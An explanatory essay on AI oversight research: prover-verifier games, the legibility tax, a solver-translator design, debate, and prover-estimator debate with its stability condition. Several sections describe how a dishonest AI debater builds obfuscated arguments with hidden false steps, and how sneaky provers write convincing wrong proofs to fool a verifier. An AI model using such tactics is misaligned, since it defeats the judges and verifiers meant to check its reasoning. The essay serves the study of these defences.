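The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

People can write a short, clear solution to every one of these grade-school problems, so a checkable solution needs little complexity. The tax is therefore not evidence that a fifth of the problems needed solutions too complex for a weak verifier. At most, it shows that this model needed some illegible working to reach certain answers.

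Even that is uncertain, because the game trained several things at once. The prover's reasoning trace was also its output, so making the output convincing changed the text the model used to find the answer. The reward sometimes favoured a convincing wrong solution over an unconvincing correct one. One model played both the helpful and sneaky provers under different prompts, which may explain why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic", and suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and having another rewrite its working as a legible solution.

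### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tested this suggestion. They first trained a *solver* only to give correct answers, then froze it. A *translator* received each problem with the solver's solution and rewrote the solution as a proof that a small verifier could check. They call a translation *faithful* if it ends in the solver's answer, right or wrong.

This required a change to the definition of completeness. Under the original definition, a prover that makes a single mistake isn't checkable, however clear its other solutions are. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct. They proved that the equilibria of their game are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and both soundness and this weaker completeness hold.

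The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it had to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer. Kim and Lee gave it the right answer so that it could avoid it. In the faithful role, a proof with an above-average score earned a positive reward if the solver was right and a negative one if the solver was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
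| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the original game | 22.3% |

The solver and translator together scored within 0.1 points of the solver alone, a difference of one problem. This follows almost directly from the design, since the translator sees the solver's answer and earns reward for repeating it. There is little evidence on the more important question of whether the translations were easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing false proofs, so the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful proofs generally became shorter and more structured, but no human judges tested them.

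The comparison with the single prover is also hard to interpret, because that prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The experiment used small, old models (Llama-2-7b for the solver and translator, Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier) and, again, grade-school problems. It shows that a system can produce a proof for the verifier while keeping the solver's accuracy, but not how much of the original loss of accuracy came from combining the two goals.

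Kim and Lee's definition of faithfulness covers only the final answer, so the translator may replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument. This is fine for a proof, because a valid proof establishes its theorem however it was found. It is less satisfactory for a plan, because readers may need to know why the model recommends it.

### Harder problems

A proof can't be graded by its final answer, because the statement to be proved is already known. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Rewarding a prover with this score would encourage it to include details that a length penalty would discourage. However, the verifier came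 from the same model family as the system that wrote the training proofs, so a high score doesn't show that a much weaker reader could check the proof.

Training for accuracy alone doesn't seem to make reasoning easier for weaker models to use. Roytburg and colleagues gave small models partial reasoning traces for competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. In mathematics and logic, the traces that helped small models more were also easier for weak monitors to verify, but this link was weaker for questions that depend on facts. None of the models that wrote the traces was trained for checkability, so the results don't show whether the prover-verifier game would work on these problems.

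### Flaws that nobody can locate

A verifier can read every line of a grade-school solution. If an argument has millions of steps, a person can check only a few of them, and a wrong argument may pass even though each step is easy to read.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to judge such arguments. Two AI systems argue about an answer. One divides its claim into smaller claims, the other disputes one of these, and they continue until a human judge can settle what remains. A dispute about a large change to a program might narrow to which library version is installed, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

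This works only if the opponent can find the weak point. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments with human debaters in which a dishonest debater could often prevent this by using an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is composite, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number *X*, and argues that it has no prime factor below *X* and none above. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range in the same way.

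Random checks hardly help. If one of an argument's million steps is false, a judge who checks 1,000 random steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. A dishonest debater can also accept that each step of an honest argument looks right but insist that one must be wrong, just as an honest debater can about a flawed argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument whose steps nearly always pass.

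Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They had more trouble with physics questions, where they found no general way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. To construct an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected many false assumptions to build on.

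Penalising long arguments would not solve this problem, because honest arguments can also be long. An expert may rely on concepts that a judge lacks, and explaining the answer without them can take far more steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

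### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim under debate is true.
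2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
4. Alice gains if the new probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
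5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

If Bob first estimates 0.9 and his later probabilities imply 0.6, Alice gains 0.3 times the current stake if she said "too high" and loses the same amount if she said "too low".

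Suppose Alice's argument holds only if ten subclaims are all true, and one is false but neither player knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, but is certain that the argument fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, the error falls to about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's errors, so she gains little.

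Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low if she often gives wrong answers. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims. For ten subclaims, that is about a billion, so the protocol is practical only if each claim splits into only a few parts. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob's strategy also requires the true answers, so nobody could use it to train him. It is not known whether ordinary training would find a good enough strategy.

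In debate, the two players must also know roughly the same things, and only the human judge is weak. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduces the protocol, Irving says that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The prover-verifier game, by contrast, worked best with a verifier far weaker than the prover.

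### What stability excludes

Bob's strategy against obfuscated arguments also works against some honest ones. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is then off by only 0.1 on each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, the theorem requires her argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of assigning probabilities to the subclaims,

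each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε ⟹ the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε

An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

One example in the paper is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 8 of 12 studies did and two of those eight are wrong, there is no longer a majority. If those two are chosen at random, each of the eight is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is wrong with probability 1, so ρ = 4. More generally, if an argument has *q* true subclaims and its conclusion fails only when at least *t* of them are wrong, ρ is *q*/*t*. An argument with ten pieces of evidence, any six of which are enough, has ρ = 2, and a proof with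 ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10.

Stability determines how much checking debate can avoid. With *d* levels of subclaims, training needs on the order of ρ*ᵈ* debates to produce a useful signal. Three levels of ten subclaims contain 1,000 basic steps. If ρ is 2, about 8 debates are enough, but if every step must hold, it takes about 1,000, so debate is no more efficient than checking every step. Beth Barnes, commenting on the 2025 post, wrote that arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step, are "out", and that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscation. The protocol is still safe for such arguments in that a dishonest Alice can't expect to gain from them, but an honest Alice may lose too.

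Alice can make some arguments more stable by adding evidence, which a length penalty would discourage. If she cites ten studies when six would support the conclusion, the other four look gratuitous, but they allow the conclusion to hold even if a few studies are wrong. The extra evidence helps only if it doesn't share the same faults, and ten studies that rely on the same faulty dataset may all fail together. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post reports a proof that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, but leaves open whether judges can tell when evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by someone outside the field, argues that this is a serious gap.

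For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean and using debate only for less exact claims. Lean would catch any false step, so these proofs don't need to be stable. But people may still be unable to follow a proof that Lean accepts, as might happen with the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
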